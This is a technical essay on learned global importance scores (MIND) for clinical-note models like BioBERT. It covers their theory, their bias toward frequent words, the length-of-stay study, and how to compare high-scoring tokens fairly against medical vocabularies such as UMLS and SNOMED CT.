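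Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table independently before computing the scores, so that the average also covers the artificial combinations. They prove that a feature with a zero score on all of these combinations is irrelevant, and that a small average there limits how much the feature can matter. The remedy suits tables better than notes, because shuffling words between patients would produce text such as "newborn" next to "hip replacement", and an analyst may not care what the model does with it.

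Computing time is a further obstacle. Applying the released anchor software to 10,000 documents took Mor and colleagues almost two days, and it still took more than an hour after they optimised the code. Du and colleagues chose integrated gradients partly because the number of steps does not grow with the length of the record. At 50 steps, 10,000 notes need 500,000 forward and backward passes, whereas leave-one-out would need about 4 million forward passes if each note had 400 tokens. These figures are for a single trained model. *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* (2021) recommends retraining the classifier on several random splits of the data and filtering out spurious keywords, and the retraining multiplies the computation.

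### Learning the scores directly

MIND skips the local scores and instead learns the factors that shrink each feature, called gates. Bahadori and Price write the problem as

minimise over g: (1/n) Σ_i [ |f(x_i) − f(g ⊙ x_i)| + λ × similarity(x_i, g ⊙ x_i) ].

Here x_i is the input for patient i, f is the model's output, g is a list of gates between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies each feature by its gate. The first term measures how much the gates change the prediction. The second penalizes leaving the input as it was. Without this penalty, setting every gate to 1 would keep the prediction unchanged but wouldn't show which features matter. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The general version also learns a constant to add to each feature, so that a closed gate can replace the feature with a typical value instead of zero.

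For text, a gate of 0 turns the token's whole embedding into zeros, the same baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for integrated gradients. After every training step, the software sets any gate below 0 to 0 and any gate above 1 to 1.

Training changes the gates but not the model. The method compares the new prediction with the model's original prediction, not with the patient's true outcome, so the scores describe the model even where it is wrong. *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Chen and Ji, 2020) describes a related method that trains word masks together with the classifier. This can make the classifier more accurate and easier to interpret, but the masks then describe the new classifier, not one that a hospital already uses.

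The gates also differ from averaged local scores because MIND adjusts them all at once, so each score measures how much the model relies on a token when many other tokens have also shrunk. The scores depend on how much the analyst allows the predictions to change. When Bahadori and Price compared two models, they held the average prediction change at 0.05 for both, since a looser limit would have let more gates close.

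### What the theorems guarantee

Bahadori and Price call a model weakly invariant to a feature if a small change in the feature never changes the output at a rate above some small constant C. Their Theorem 1 states that the best gate for such a feature is exactly 0, provided that λ is large enough compared with C. In symbols, the condition is

λ ≥ C × Σ_i |x_i| / Σ_i x_i²,

where x_i is now the feature's value for patient i. The proof compares costs and savings. Closing the gate slightly further moves patient i's prediction by at most C|x_i| per unit of closing, and it saves λx_i² in penalty. If λ satisfies the condition, the total saving exceeds the total cost at every point, so the gate closes completely.

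The theorem measures similarity by the inner product of the original and gated inputs, whereas the experiments use other measures. The theorem also shows only that a feature that hardly affects the model gets a gate of 0. The converse does not hold, because a large enough λ sets every gate to 0.

A linear model makes the behaviour easier to see. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of features with mean zero, and β is one feature's weight. If the features are uncorrelated and the objective uses the squared prediction change instead of the absolute one, the solution is

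g = 1 − λ/(2β²),

with negative values set to 0. For λ = 0.5, weights of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 give gates of 0, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.98. Larger weights get higher scores, but the scores bunch together near 1, so a gap of 0.04 at the top of a list can correspond to a doubling of the weight. A weight of −2 gives the same gate as +2, which is why MIND scores carry no direction.

### Why frequent words score higher

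A feature's frequency makes no difference in this formula. Shrinking a feature that is nearly always zero barely changes the predictions on average, but it also reduces the penalty only slightly, and the two effects cancel.

On clinical notes, however, Bahadori and Price used a different penalty. They added up the gates themselves (an L1 penalty), so closing the gate of a rare token saves as much as closing the gate of a common one. They do not derive what this does to the scores, but the linear model can be worked through again with the new penalty. Let s² be the variance of the feature. The average squared prediction change is β²s²(1 − g)², so the quantity to minimise for one word is

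β²s²(1 − g)² + λg.

Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives 2β²s²(1 − g) = λ, and therefore

g = 1 − λ/(2β²s²),

again with negative values set to 0. If the feature records whether a word is present, and the word occurs in a share q of notes, then s² = q(1 − q). With λ = 0.01 and β = 1, three words with identical effects get very different scores:

| Share of notes containing the word | Variance s² | Gate |
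| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.49 |
| 0.004 | 0.0040 | 0 |

The word in 1% of notes would need a weight of about 5 to reach 0.98. The word in 0.4% of notes moves the prediction as much as the others whenever it occurs, but it gets the same score as a word the model ignores.

The squared loss is a simplification, but a word's frequency also affects its gate under the absolute loss. For a single word that is either present or absent, the average prediction change under that loss is |β|q(1 − g). Both this change and the penalty λg are linear in g, so the best gate is 1 if |β|q is greater than λ and 0 if it is smaller. The product |β|q is the word's absolute sum of effects divided by the number of notes. In this respect, MIND with an L1 penalty resembles the absolute sum more than the absolute mean, and like the sum, it favors common words.

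BioBERT is not linear, so the size of the effect there has to be measured, but the direction matches Bahadori and Price's finding that frequent tokens tended to score higher. A high score therefore means something different for a common word, which may have had a small effect many times, than for a rare word, which must have had a large effect wherever it occurred.

### Words that occur together

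Correlation changes the gates as well. Return to the original penalty and take two features with variance 1, a correlation of 0.9, and λ = 1.5. If the features were uncorrelated, weights of 1 or −1 would give each a gate of 0.25. With the correlation, the result depends on the signs:

| Weights | Gates if uncorrelated | Gates with correlation 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.605 and 0.605 |
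| 1 and −1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 and 0 |

In the first row, the two features usually rise together and push the output the same way. Shrinking both produces errors that add up, so both gates stay fairly open. In the second row, the features mostly cancel each other. Removing both causes a mean squared change of only 0.2, while removing one causes a change of 1 because nothing then offsets the other. Two features can therefore both score 0 even though the model uses them, because their effects mostly cancel.

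Bahadori and Price summarise the effect as correlated features sharing the MIND score. In the first row, both scores more than double, so the features are not dividing a fixed amount of credit, as they would with Shapley values. Word pieces are likely to show such effects, since the fragments of "lymphoma", for example, tend to occur together.

The published formula for correlated features finds the best gates without any limits, then sets those below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. When features correlate, the result is not always the best solution within those limits, because moving one gate changes the best value for the other. For example, with weights of 1 and 0.2, a correlation of 0.9 and λ = 0.05, the solution without limits is about 1.46 and −1.70, which the formula changes to 1 and 0. But once the first gate is at 1, the best value for the second is 0.375, so the formula gives a score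 of 0 to a feature that should get a moderate one. The software is less prone to this error because it corrects the gates after every step and lets the others readjust.

### How MIND compares with averaged local scores

Bahadori and Price compared MIND with averaged local scores on models that predict death in hospital from intensive-care measurements. The inputs were 17 variables, such as heart rate and blood pressure, each recorded at 60 time points, plus 17 indicators of whether a measurement was missing. They trained the gates 24 times from different random starting points and averaged the five best runs. For the local methods, they averaged absolute scores over 100 randomly chosen patients.

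The table shows rank correlations with the MIND scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Saliency here is the size of the gradient, not multiplied by the input. The LSTM network processes the measurements in time order, and the CNN applies small filters along the series.

| Model | Saliency | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 0.723 | 0.438 | 0.441 |
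| Transformer | 0.859 | 0.110 | 0.162 |
| CNN | −0.050 | 0.076 | −0.031 |

MIND's scores mostly agree with saliency on the first two models, but not on the CNN. The agreement is plausible because Theorem 1, like saliency, concerns how steeply the output responds to each feature. With only 34 inputs, the transformer's correlations of 0.110 and 0.162 are too small to distinguish from chance. Bahadori and Price conclude that averaging one of these local methods cannot replace MIND.

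The low correlations do not show which scores are more faithful. Some disagreement is expected because MIND shrinks all the features together, while the local methods divide up individual predictions. For example, the total score on a standard coma scale got a low MIND score on the LSTM. Bahadori and Price attribute this to the scale's component scores, which are also inputs and already contain the same information. A clinician who saw only the low score might conclude that the model does not use the patient's level of consciousness, when it can get that information from the components.

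## The BioBERT length-of-stay study

The intensive-care models have 34 inputs, few enough for a clinician to consider one by one, while BioBERT's vocabulary has almost 29,000 entries. A workshop version of Bahadori and Price's paper covered only the intensive-care measurements. In the extended version, they also applied MIND to BioBERT and checked whether the high-scoring tokens were medical.

### Data and training

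The study fine-tuned BioBERT to predict length of stay in hours from the first-day notes of 49,212 patients in MIMIC-III. Fine-tuning minimised the L1 loss, which is the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual stays. An error of 48 hours therefore adds twice as much to the loss as an error of 24 hours, rather than four times as much, as it would under a squared loss.

They then learned one gate per token, with a penalty weight λ of 0.1, and stopped training the gates when predictions had changed by an average of 0.08 hours, or about five minutes.

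The figure of 49,212 patients is probably a count of hospital admissions, because the whole MIMIC database holds only 46,520 distinct patients, according to its documentation. Its admissions table has 58,976 rows, and one patient can account for several of them. The error doesn't affect the scores, but some patients' notes probably appear more than once.

Using first-day notes is a strength of the design because they cannot describe what happened in the second week, although they can contain plans, like the rehab booking in the invented example. Later benchmarks are not always as strict. *BRIDGE* (2025), a collection of clinical tasks for large language models, also includes length of stay from MIMIC-III, but its input is admission information extracted from discharge summaries, which clinicians write at the end of the stay. The model must also choose one of four classes instead of predicting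 a number of hours, and this difference matters for the word lists below.

Whether five minutes is a tight limit for a forecast of several days depends on how much the forecasts vary between patients. If the fine-tuned model had learned to predict roughly the same stay for everybody, almost any gate could close without changing the output. Bahadori and Price report no prediction error for BioBERT, so this is hard to rule out. They do report an AUC of 0.86 for the intensive-care LSTM, meaning that in 86% of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the model gives the patient who died a higher risk.

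### A small difference with a tiny p-value

Bahadori and Price counted a token as medical if it appeared in Merriam-Webster's medical dictionary. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean MIND score was 0.117 for all tokens and 0.140 for those in the dictionary, a difference of 0.023. In the workshop version, the mean scores for the LSTM's inputs were 0.230 for actual measurements and 0.049 for missing-value indicators. That experiment used a different penalty and far fewer inputs, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they show roughly what a clear separation looks like with this method.

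Bahadori and Price also compared the full distributions of scores with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test compares the share of each group that scores at or below every possible cut-off, and its statistic D is the largest difference between the two shares. They found D = 0.146, or 14.6 percentage points. For example, the largest difference might be at a cut-off of 0.1, with 60% of one group and 45.4% of the other scoring at or below it.

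D also shows how well the score can be used to guess a token's group. Suppose someone picks one of the two groups by tossing a coin, draws a random token from it, and reveals only the token's score. An analyst who uses the best cut-off will name the right group 57.3% of the time (50% plus half of D), compared with 50% for guessing blindly. The score therefore gives only a little information about whether a token is medical.

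The p-value is 4.25 × 10⁻⁶³, which looks much more impressive. It is the probability of a gap at least this large if both groups came from the same distribution. For large groups of sizes n and m, it is approximately

p ≈ 2 exp(−2D² × nm/(n + m)).

The group sizes are in the exponent, so a modest D gives a very small p-value once there are thousands of tokens. Solving the formula for the published values gives nm/(n + m) ≈ 3,385. This fraction is always smaller than either group, so the dictionary must have matched more than 3,385 tokens. If the comparison used the whole vocabulary of 28,996 tokens, about 3,830 were medical if the other group was all tokens, or about 3,910 if it was only the non-medical ones. With 40 medical tokens and the same D, p would be about 0.36, which is not statistically significant.

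The p-value calculation also requires independent scores, but MIND trains all the gates together, so the scores are not independent. This probably doesn't change the conclusion that the difference is more than chance. But the p-value doesn't show whether the difference is large or what causes it.

### Frequency as a rival explanation

One possible cause is frequency. A token's score correlated with how often it occurs, at 0.641 for medical tokens and 0.419 for the others. The previous section showed why the L1 penalty favors common tokens. Bahadori and Price make a related point about the low score of capillary refill rate (how fast colour returns to skin after pressure) in the LSTM. Staff had recorded it at only 0.28% of time points, so Bahadori and Price would not expect it to help predict the outcome for many patients.

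Many tokens in BioBERT's general-English vocabulary must be rare or absent in ward notes, and the penalty pushes their scores towards 0. The average over all tokens includes these scores, though they are little evidence of how the model treats hospital text. If dictionary words are more common in the notes than the average token in the vocabulary, they would score higher even in a model that treated medical and ordinary words alike.

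The effect could also go in the opposite direction, because the most common words, such as "and", are not medical. The two correlations do not show which effect is larger. A fair comparison has to match medical and other tokens on frequency.

The dictionary is only a rough guide to which tokens are medical. One high-scoring token, "surf", is probably the first piece of "surfactant", a treatment for the immature lungs of premature babies, but a dictionary lookup would most likely count it as non-medical. Such mistakes mix the two groups and could make the difference between them look smaller than it is.

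### Reading the word lists

Bahadori and Price also publish examples of tokens with high and low scores. These are some of them:

| High scores | Low scores |
| --- | --- |
| premature, infant, twin, pneumonia | compared, please |
| with, no, for, and | flutter, cavity, apex, mouth |

The first row is encouraging, because prematurity and pneumonia plausibly affect how long a patient stays and the word "please" does not. The second row is harder to explain if the model relies mainly on medical terms.

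The stopping point of 0.08 hours helps explain how "premature" and "and" can end up on the same list. If "premature" occurs in 1% of notes and removing it would change each of those forecasts by 500 hours, closing its gate would change the average prediction by 5 hours, more than 60 times the change at which training stopped. The word "and" occurs in nearly every note, so closing its gate would reach the stopping point if it moved each forecast by just five minutes.

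There are other possible reasons for the high scores of common words:

- They may carry meaning. "No" reverses what follows it, and "with" often introduces a complication, as in "pneumonia with effusion".
- They may mark a style. Some staff write full sentences and others write fragments, and the style could indicate which kind of unit the note comes from.
- They may be a side effect of the method. Shrinking "and" alters almost every note, and turns it into an input unlike anything BioBERT met in training. The forecast may shift simply because the input has become strange.

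I would not count these words as evidence that the model is broken, 

but they are no evidence that it relies on medicine either, and the score cannot separate these explanations.

The low-scoring words need the same care. "Flutter" usually refers to atrial flutter, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm, and "apex" to the tip of the heart or of a lung. "Flutter" may score low because the model ignores it, because it is rare in first-day notes, or because "atrial" next to it already supplies the information. Bahadori and Price saw something similar in the LSTM, where mean arterial pressure scored lower than systolic and diastolic pressure, from which clinicians can estimate it. Even if the model ignores "flutter", that may be correct, since a medical word may be of little use in predicting when a patient will go home.

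### What "premature" and "twin" reveal about the patients

Together, "premature", "infant", "twin" and "surf" strongly suggest that the data included newborns, although cardiologists also use "premature" for early heartbeats. Johnson and colleagues count 7,870 newborns in MIMIC-III, who would make up about 16% of the 49,212 records if all were included. Newborns' stays can be very different from those of adults.

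Seaton, Barker and colleagues (*Estimating neonatal length of stay for babies born very preterm*, 2018) studied 20,571 babies in England. Among those who survived to discharge, the median stay was 123 days for babies born at 24 weeks and 34 days for those born at 31 weeks. In three Shenzhen hospitals, Rao, Yu and colleagues (*Variations in length of stay among surviving preterm infants*, 2025) found medians of 78 days for babies born before 28 weeks and 8 days for those born only slightly early, at 34 to 36 weeks.

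These babies strongly influence a model that predicts hours. If a baby stays 78 days and the model forecasts the adult median of 6.9, the error is about 1,700 hours, which adds as much to the L1 loss as one-day errors on 71 other patients. Fine-tuning therefore strongly rewards recognising premature babies, and any word that identifies them becomes useful. The effect would be weaker with four classes like those of van Aken and colleagues, where the top class is anything over 14 days, because a 20-day stay and a 123-day stay would count the same.

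A high score for "premature" is sensible, but it may show only that the model can distinguish a neonatal unit from an adult ward. It is weak evidence about which words matter for a 60-year-old with pneumonia. Relearning the gates on adult notes alone would test that more directly.

"Twin" is less direct evidence. In the Shenzhen data, babies from multiple births stayed 12% longer than single babies, but the difference disappeared once Rao and colleagues adjusted for gestational age, birth weight and other factors (ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.03). Twins seem to stay longer mostly because they tend to be born earlier and smaller. A model that relies on "twin" may be treating it as a proxy for prematurity, or just as a sign that the patient is a newborn. Either could work well in this dataset but mislead for healthy twins born near term.

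Surfactant is more directly related to the illness. In Shenzhen, 89% of babies born before 28 weeks received it, compared with 3% of those born at 34 to 36 weeks. Babies who received it stayed 3.5 times as long as those who did not, or 1.2 times as long after adjustment. If "surf" does come from "surfactant", it is better evidence for a long stay than "twin", even though "twin" is easier to read.

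### The conclusion and the missing tests

Bahadori and Price conclude that examples like these help ensure that the model uses the right tokens. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that dictionary tokens had somewhat higher gates on average and that some of the highest-scoring tokens make clinical sense. "Ensure" is too strong when "for" and "and" are also near the top of the list. Bahadori and Price also did not define in advance what a wrong list would look like, so it is unclear which result would have counted against the model.

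MIND scores have no sign, so the list would look just as good if the model had learned that pneumonia shortens a stay.

Some of the checks that would help do appear in the paper, but only for the intensive-care models. Bahadori and Price scrambled those models' weights to see whether the scores changed, and compared MIND with averaged local scores. They report neither check for BioBERT. Nor do they report:

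- how accurate its forecasts are;
- whether medical tokens still score higher than other tokens of the same frequency;
- whether deleting high-scoring words from the notes changes the forecasts more than deleting other words;
- whether clinicians would choose the same words;
- whether the scores hold up when newborns and adults are analysed separately.

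## Comparing scores with a medical dictionary fairly

The BioBERT study could not show whether dictionary tokens scored higher because they are medical or because they are common. To find out, an analyst has to choose a list of medical terms, match the notes to it, check the matches, and then compare medical words with other words of similar frequency. It is best to settle the list and the matching rules before looking at any scores, because an analyst who has seen the scores can easily find reasons to count a high-scoring word as medical.

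### Choosing the list

A printed dictionary is the simplest choice. Bahadori and Price call theirs a best effort, since many words have both medical and everyday uses.

The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) maintains, is far larger. It merges many vocabularies and groups terms with the same meaning into concepts, each with an identifier called a CUI. For example, *UmlsBERT* (Michalopoulos, Wang and colleagues, 2020) explains that "lungs" and "pulmonary" share the identifier C0024109. Each concept also has at least one semantic type, a broad category such as "Body Part, Organ, or Organ Component" for "heart" or "Pathologic Function" for "inflammation". The May 2026 release has about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 vocabularies (NLM, *UMLS 2026AA Release Available*, 2026).

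A list this long includes many ordinary words. Memarzadeh, Ghadiri and colleagues (2023), in *Applying unsupervised keyphrase methods on concepts extracted from discharge sheets*, matched MIMIC-III discharge summaries to UMLS, and one patient's concepts included "date/time", "machine" and "done". Counting every UMLS match as medical would include these words too. The usual remedy is to keep only certain semantic types, such as diseases, procedures, body parts and drugs. NLM also publishes a coarser set of semantic groups that covers 99.5% of concepts, which leaves fewer decisions to make and report.

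SNOMED CT is one of the vocabularies inside UMLS. *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (SNOMED International, 2026) describes it as a common language for indexing, storing and retrieving clinical data. It arranges concepts in a hierarchy, so an analyst can select whole branches. *SNO-PI* (Songsiritat, 2026), which describes a system for linking notes to SNOMED CT, reports roughly 219,000 concepts in the branches for clinical findings, procedures and body structures. Selecting by branch kept about 22% of the clinicians' annotations that a filter on the category labels in concept names would have dropped.

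None of these lists is made for a particular prediction. A filtered list would keep "flutter" but probably omit "alone", which was fair evidence in the invented example. Clinicians can include words like "alone" in a short list they write for the task without seeing the scores. Comparisons with this list and the general list measure different things, so both results are worth reporting.

### Matching whole words and phrases

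Bahadori and Price looked up tokens, many of which are only parts of words. Memarzadeh and colleagues show how different models split "coronary arteriosclerosis":

| Model | Tokens |
| --- | --- |
| BERT | corona, ##ry, arte, ##rio, ##sc, ##ler, ##osis |
| BioClinicalBERT | co, ##rona, ##ry, art, ##eri, ##os, ##cle, ##rosis |
| SciBERT | coronary, arterios, ##cle, ##rosis |
| PubMedBERT | coronary, arteri, ##osclerosis |

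SciBERT and PubMedBERT have vocabularies built from scientific and biomedical text, but BioClinicalBERT uses BioBERT's vocabulary, so the length-of-stay model would have received the same eight pieces. Looking up each piece separately never finds the disease, but it may find other words, such as "art", or "os" (Latin for bone or mouth) if the software ignores the "##". BERT's first piece, "corona", suggests a different disease. *Enhancing Clinical Concept Extraction with Contextual Embeddings* (2019) reports that BERT splits "appendicitis" into "app", "end", "icit" and "is", three of which are everyday words.

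Tokenisers usually split medical terms this way. Jiménez Gutiérrez, Sun and Su (2023), in *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization*, compared tokenisers' splits with human judgements of where biomedical words divide into meaningful parts. On a scale from 0 to 100, BERT's tokeniser scored 16.2 and PubMedBERT's 19.2. They then built a tokeniser that scored 48.5 and pretrained a model with it, but this model was hardly any better at recognising medical terms than one that used PubMedBERT's tokeniser. Bad splits therefore seem to be less of a problem for the model than for someone looking up its tokens in a medical dictionary.

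In a sample of medical text, *CharacterBERT* (2020) found that about 13% of word occurrences were split by BERT's general vocabulary but kept whole by a medical one. A token lookup puts most of the resulting fragments in the non-medical group. The medical terms that stay whole, such as "insulin", tend to be common, which alone could make the medical group look more frequent than medical language is.

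An analyst can fix this by joining the pieces back into words, giving each word one score, and looking up the words. For local scores, the sums or joint removals described earlier already work. MIND needs a change because all words that contain "##ry" share that piece's gate. An analyst could learn one gate per word and apply it to all of that word's pieces, or compare only words that are single tokens and report how many words this excludes.

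The software should look for phrases before single words, so that it matches "coronary arteriosclerosis" as a unit instead of just "coronary". "Failure" and "distress", which both score high in the BioBERT study, are ordinary words by themselves, but they name serious conditions when they follow "respiratory", another high scorer. Cutting text into phrases of a fixed length does not solve this, because it can combine words from separate terms. When Memarzadeh and colleagues ran keyphrase software on a list of concept names, it joined the end of one name to the start of the next and produced "bicarbonates coronary".

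### Words that a lookup gets wrong

Some words, like "discharge", need their own rule because they have more than one sense. "Positive" can describe a blood test or a mood, and "culture" can mean a laboratory test or a patient's background. For local scores, the analyst can label each occurrence by its context. A global score combines a word's senses, so the accurate label is "ambiguous". The analyst can run the comparison twice, counting the ambiguous words first as medical and then as non-medical, to see how much the result depends on them.

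Abbreviations cause stranger mistakes. The concepts that Memarzadeh and colleagues list for their example patient include nicotinamide adenine dinucleotide, bromdimethoxyamphetamine and lanthanum. Nicotinamide adenine dinucleotide is a molecule abbreviated NAD, which in an examination note usually means "no acute distress" or "no abnormality detected". Bromdimethoxyamphetamine is a hallucinogen known as DOB, so the note probably gave a date of birth. Lanthanum has the symbol La, which may have stood for the left atrium. All three would count as medical matches, two of them as drugs or chemicals that the patient never received.

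Lookups can also miss abbreviations. *Complexities, variations, and errors of numbering within clinical notes* reports that "TIIDM", for type 2 diabetes, appeared in nearly 1,000 notes but not in UMLS, which does have "T2DM". A hospital's local abbreviations therefore belong on the list.

Numbers are never in a medical dictionary, though "38.9" may be the most medically meaningful item in a sentence. They can be grouped separately or, better, attached to what they measure. Attaching them takes work because formats vary. A weight may be written with "pounds", "lbs", "lb" or "#", or with no unit.

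The benchmark that Songsiritat used links both "no pneumonia" and a family history of pneumonia to the plain concept of pneumonia. That is fine for deciding whether "pneumonia" is a medical word, but not for deciding what the model has learned from it. Memarzadeh and colleagues instead put "NOT" in front of negated concepts. The words "no" and "denies" should also be in a separate group, since counting them as non-medical would penalise a model for handling negation properly.

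Software that finds negated terms is unreliable. NegEx, a widely used program based on lists of trigger phrases, had a precision of 84.5% (the share of its findings that are right) and a recall of 82.4% (the share of true cases that it finds) on discharge summaries, according to *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text*. On pathology reports, precision ranged from 19% to 84%, depending on the section. Wu, Miller and colleagues (2014) found in *Negation's Not Solved* that such programs do worse on kinds of clinical text they were not developed or trained on.

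### How often automatic matching fails

Published accuracy figures for matching software vary widely. Reátegui and Ratté (2018), in *Comparison of MetaMap and cTAKES for entity extraction in clinical notes*, tested two standard programs on disease names in discharge summaries. After merging similar concepts, they got F-scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.88 for MetaMap and 0.89 for cTAKES. *Clinical Concept Extraction with Lexical Semantics to Support Automatic Annotation* reports a precision of 47.3% and a recall of 36% for MetaMap on another set of clinical notes. The first test was easier because it covered a limited set of diseases and counted near misses as correct.

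The SNOMED CT benchmark is stricter. It continues a competition that Davidson, Hardman and colleagues (2025) described in *SNOMED CT entity linking challenge*. For each concept, the benchmark divides the number of characters that both the system and the clinicians marked by the number that either marked, and averages the results over concepts. In October 2026, Songsiritat's system led with 0.539, and a dictionary-based system scored 0.458. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.85. Some of their differences were due to habit. For example, they marked every occurrence of "pcp" in 32 notes and none in 38.

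These scores are too pessimistic for a dictionary comparison, which depends only on whether a term is medical. A system that answers "renal calculus" when the right concept is "staghorn calculus" (a large, branching kidney stone) gets no credit, even though both are medical. The comparison is distorted by errors such as reading a date of birth as a drug, which count a non-medical term as medical.

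General-purpose chatbot models often assign codes that are wrong or don't exist. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced. Without a search tool, 11% to 19% of the codes they produced did not exist in the edition of SNOMED CT used for the test. Nonexistent codes are easy to filter out, but the best model's real codes were right only 52% of the time, even though it was given the location of every term. The comparison favours a competing product sold by Born and colleagues' employer, because they used it to re-annotate the test notes. KIRI, the dictionary-based system that won the original competition, reached 77% precision and 78% recall on the same notes.

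Suppose a matcher is about that accurate. Of 1,000 words, 100 are medical, with a mean score of 0.30, and 900 are not, with a mean of 0.10. The matcher finds 78 of the medical words and wrongly labels 23 others as medical. If its mistakes are unrelated to the scores, the words it labels medical have a mean of about 0.25 and the rest about 0.10, so the measured gap is about 0.15 instead of 0.20.

The matching mistakes are probably not random. Songsiritat's system correctly linked 86% of mentions when the concept had appeared in its training notes, but only 69% when it had not. If a matcher misses rare terms more often, the medical group will contain too many common words. MIND tends to give common words higher scores, so matching errors can create a gap between the groups as well as hide one. A sensible precaution is to have someone who has not seen the scores label a few hundred words by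 hand, including rare ones, and to report the matcher's precision and recall on that sample.

### Comparing words of similar frequency

Once the labels are ready, the comparison needs an effect size, which measures how much the scores of medical words and other words differ. One option is the difference in mean scores. Another is the probability that a random medical word scores higher than a random other word, counting ties as half, where 0.5 means no difference. Readers who will see only the top of the list may care more about how the share of medical words in the top k compares with their share of all words.

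Frequency can distort every one of these measures. In this invented example, a word's score depends only on how common it is:

| Group | Medical words | Other words | Score of every word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 40 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Rare | 60 | 840 | 0.08 |

The mean score is (40 × 0.50 + 60 × 0.08) / 100 = 0.248 for medical words and (60 × 0.50 + 840 × 0.08) / 900 = 0.108 for other words. Medical words score more than twice as high on average, even though a medical word and another word of the same frequency always have the same score. The gap arises entirely because 40% of the medical words are common, compared with about 7% of the others.

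The alternative measures are no more reliable. A random medical word scores higher than a random other word with probability 0.67. Medical words make up 40% of the top 100 words and 10% of the vocabulary. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov formula from the previous section gives a p-value of about 4 in a billion. An analyst could report all three results accurately and still be wrong to conclude that the model prefers medical words.

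The solution is to sort the words into frequency bands and compare them within each band. If band b contains m_b of the M medical words, then

matched gap = Σ_b (m_b / M) × (mean medical score in b − mean other score in b).

In the example, the matched gap is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0 = 0. If the common medical words instead scored 0.56 and the other common words 0.46, the raw gap would rise from 0.14 to about 0.17, and the matched gap would be 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04. Most of the raw gap would still come from frequency, but not all of it.

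To find out whether chance could explain a matched gap, the analyst shuffles the medical labels within each band, so that every band keeps its number of medical words, and recalculates the gap. After 9,999 shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one) / 10,000.

In the original example, every shuffle gives a gap of 0, the same as the real one, so p = 1. Shuffling across the whole vocabulary would not work because it would put only about 10 medical words in the common band instead of 40, making the raw gap of 0.14 look very unlikely to occur by chance. Shuffling within bands also works for the top-k share. In the example, it always leaves 40 medical words in the top 100.

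If the bands are too wide, medical words may still be more common than the others inside a band, and if they are too narrow, some will contain no medical words or nothing to compare them with. Repeating the test with, for example, 10, 20 and 40 bands shows whether the result depends on their width. The band with the most common words will consist largely of words like "and" and "with", which differ from medical words in grammar as well as subject, so the result is worth checking without that band. Words in the same phrase, such as "respiratory" and "distress", should keep their labels together during shuffling, because their scores are not independent.

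Bahadori and Price's published figures are not detailed enough to calculate the matched gap for BioBERT. Even a clear gap would have to be compared with the gap that the same procedure produces for a control model trained on scrambled labels.

### Giving the model concepts instead of words

Another approach is to match the text to medical concepts first, then train the model on those concepts. Kotula, Martin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* to predict whether adults on ordinary hospital wards would die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. They developed their models on 284,302 patients in Chicago and tested them on 248,055 in Wisconsin.

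The models received 55 structured variables, including vital signs and laboratory results, and concepts that cTAKES had extracted from the notes. Kotula and colleagues kept the 31,418 concepts that appeared in at least 5 Chicago admissions and also occurred in Wisconsin. At each time point, a model received the 360 most recent distinct concepts. Kotula and colleagues tried five ways of encoding the concepts. The simplest gave each concept its own learned embedding. Others started from embeddings that reflected the concepts' names, or merged related concepts into about 1,100 to 1,200 groups.

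The concepts added little. On the main measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (higher is better), the best model with concepts scored 0.208 and a model with only the structured variables scored 0.199. The model with the simplest encoding did worst, at 0.158. Kotula and colleagues calculated importance scores for the concepts in that model because it was the easiest to explain. Its important concepts included "nothing by mouth", "chemotherapy", "transplanted tissue" and "dialysis procedure".

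To get these global scores, they computed integrated gradients for 5,000 Wisconsin patients and added up each concept's signed scores across embedding dimensions, time points and hospital stays. They then multiplied the sum by the concept's inverse document frequency, log(N/df), where N is the number of stays and df is the number that contain the concept. This is meant to adjust for frequency, but it does so only partly. Suppose every stay that contains a concept adds exactly 1 to its sum:

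| Stays containing the concept | Sum | log(N/df) | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 6.9 | 35 |
| 50 | 50 | 4.6 | 230 |
| 1,839 | 1,839 | 1.0 | 1,839 |
| 4,500 | 4,500 | 0.11 | 474 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

All five concepts have the same effect wherever they occur, yet their scores range from 0 to 1,839. When effects are equal, the formula gives the highest scores to concepts found in about 37% of stays. It gives 0 to any concept found in all stays, however strongly the model depends on it. Dividing the sum by df would give all five a score of 1, though the scores of the rarest concepts would then be noisy.

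When a model receives almost nothing from the notes except medical concepts, its top concepts will look medical whatever it has learned, so checking them against a dictionary is pointless. The concepts can still be poor evidence. For example, "nothing by mouth" is often an instruction before a planned procedure. Matching errors also become part of the model's input, so a date of birth that the software matches to a hallucinogen could influence a prediction. Near-synonyms can also split importance between them. The example patient in Memarzadeh and colleagues' paper had separate concepts for coronary heart disease, one-vessel coronary disease and coronary arteriosclerosis, each of which would get its own score. Merging related concepts reduces that problem but makes the list less specific.

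In UmlsBERT, Michalopoulos and colleagues kept the words and added a second embedding for the semantic type of each word that cTAKES recognised, using the 44 types they found in the model's vocabulary. The model therefore receives "heart" both as a word and as a body part, while a word with no clinical meaning in UMLS gets no second embedding. Since ordinary words remain in the input, importance scores can still show that such a model relies on "and" or "with".

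## Randomising the model to test the scores

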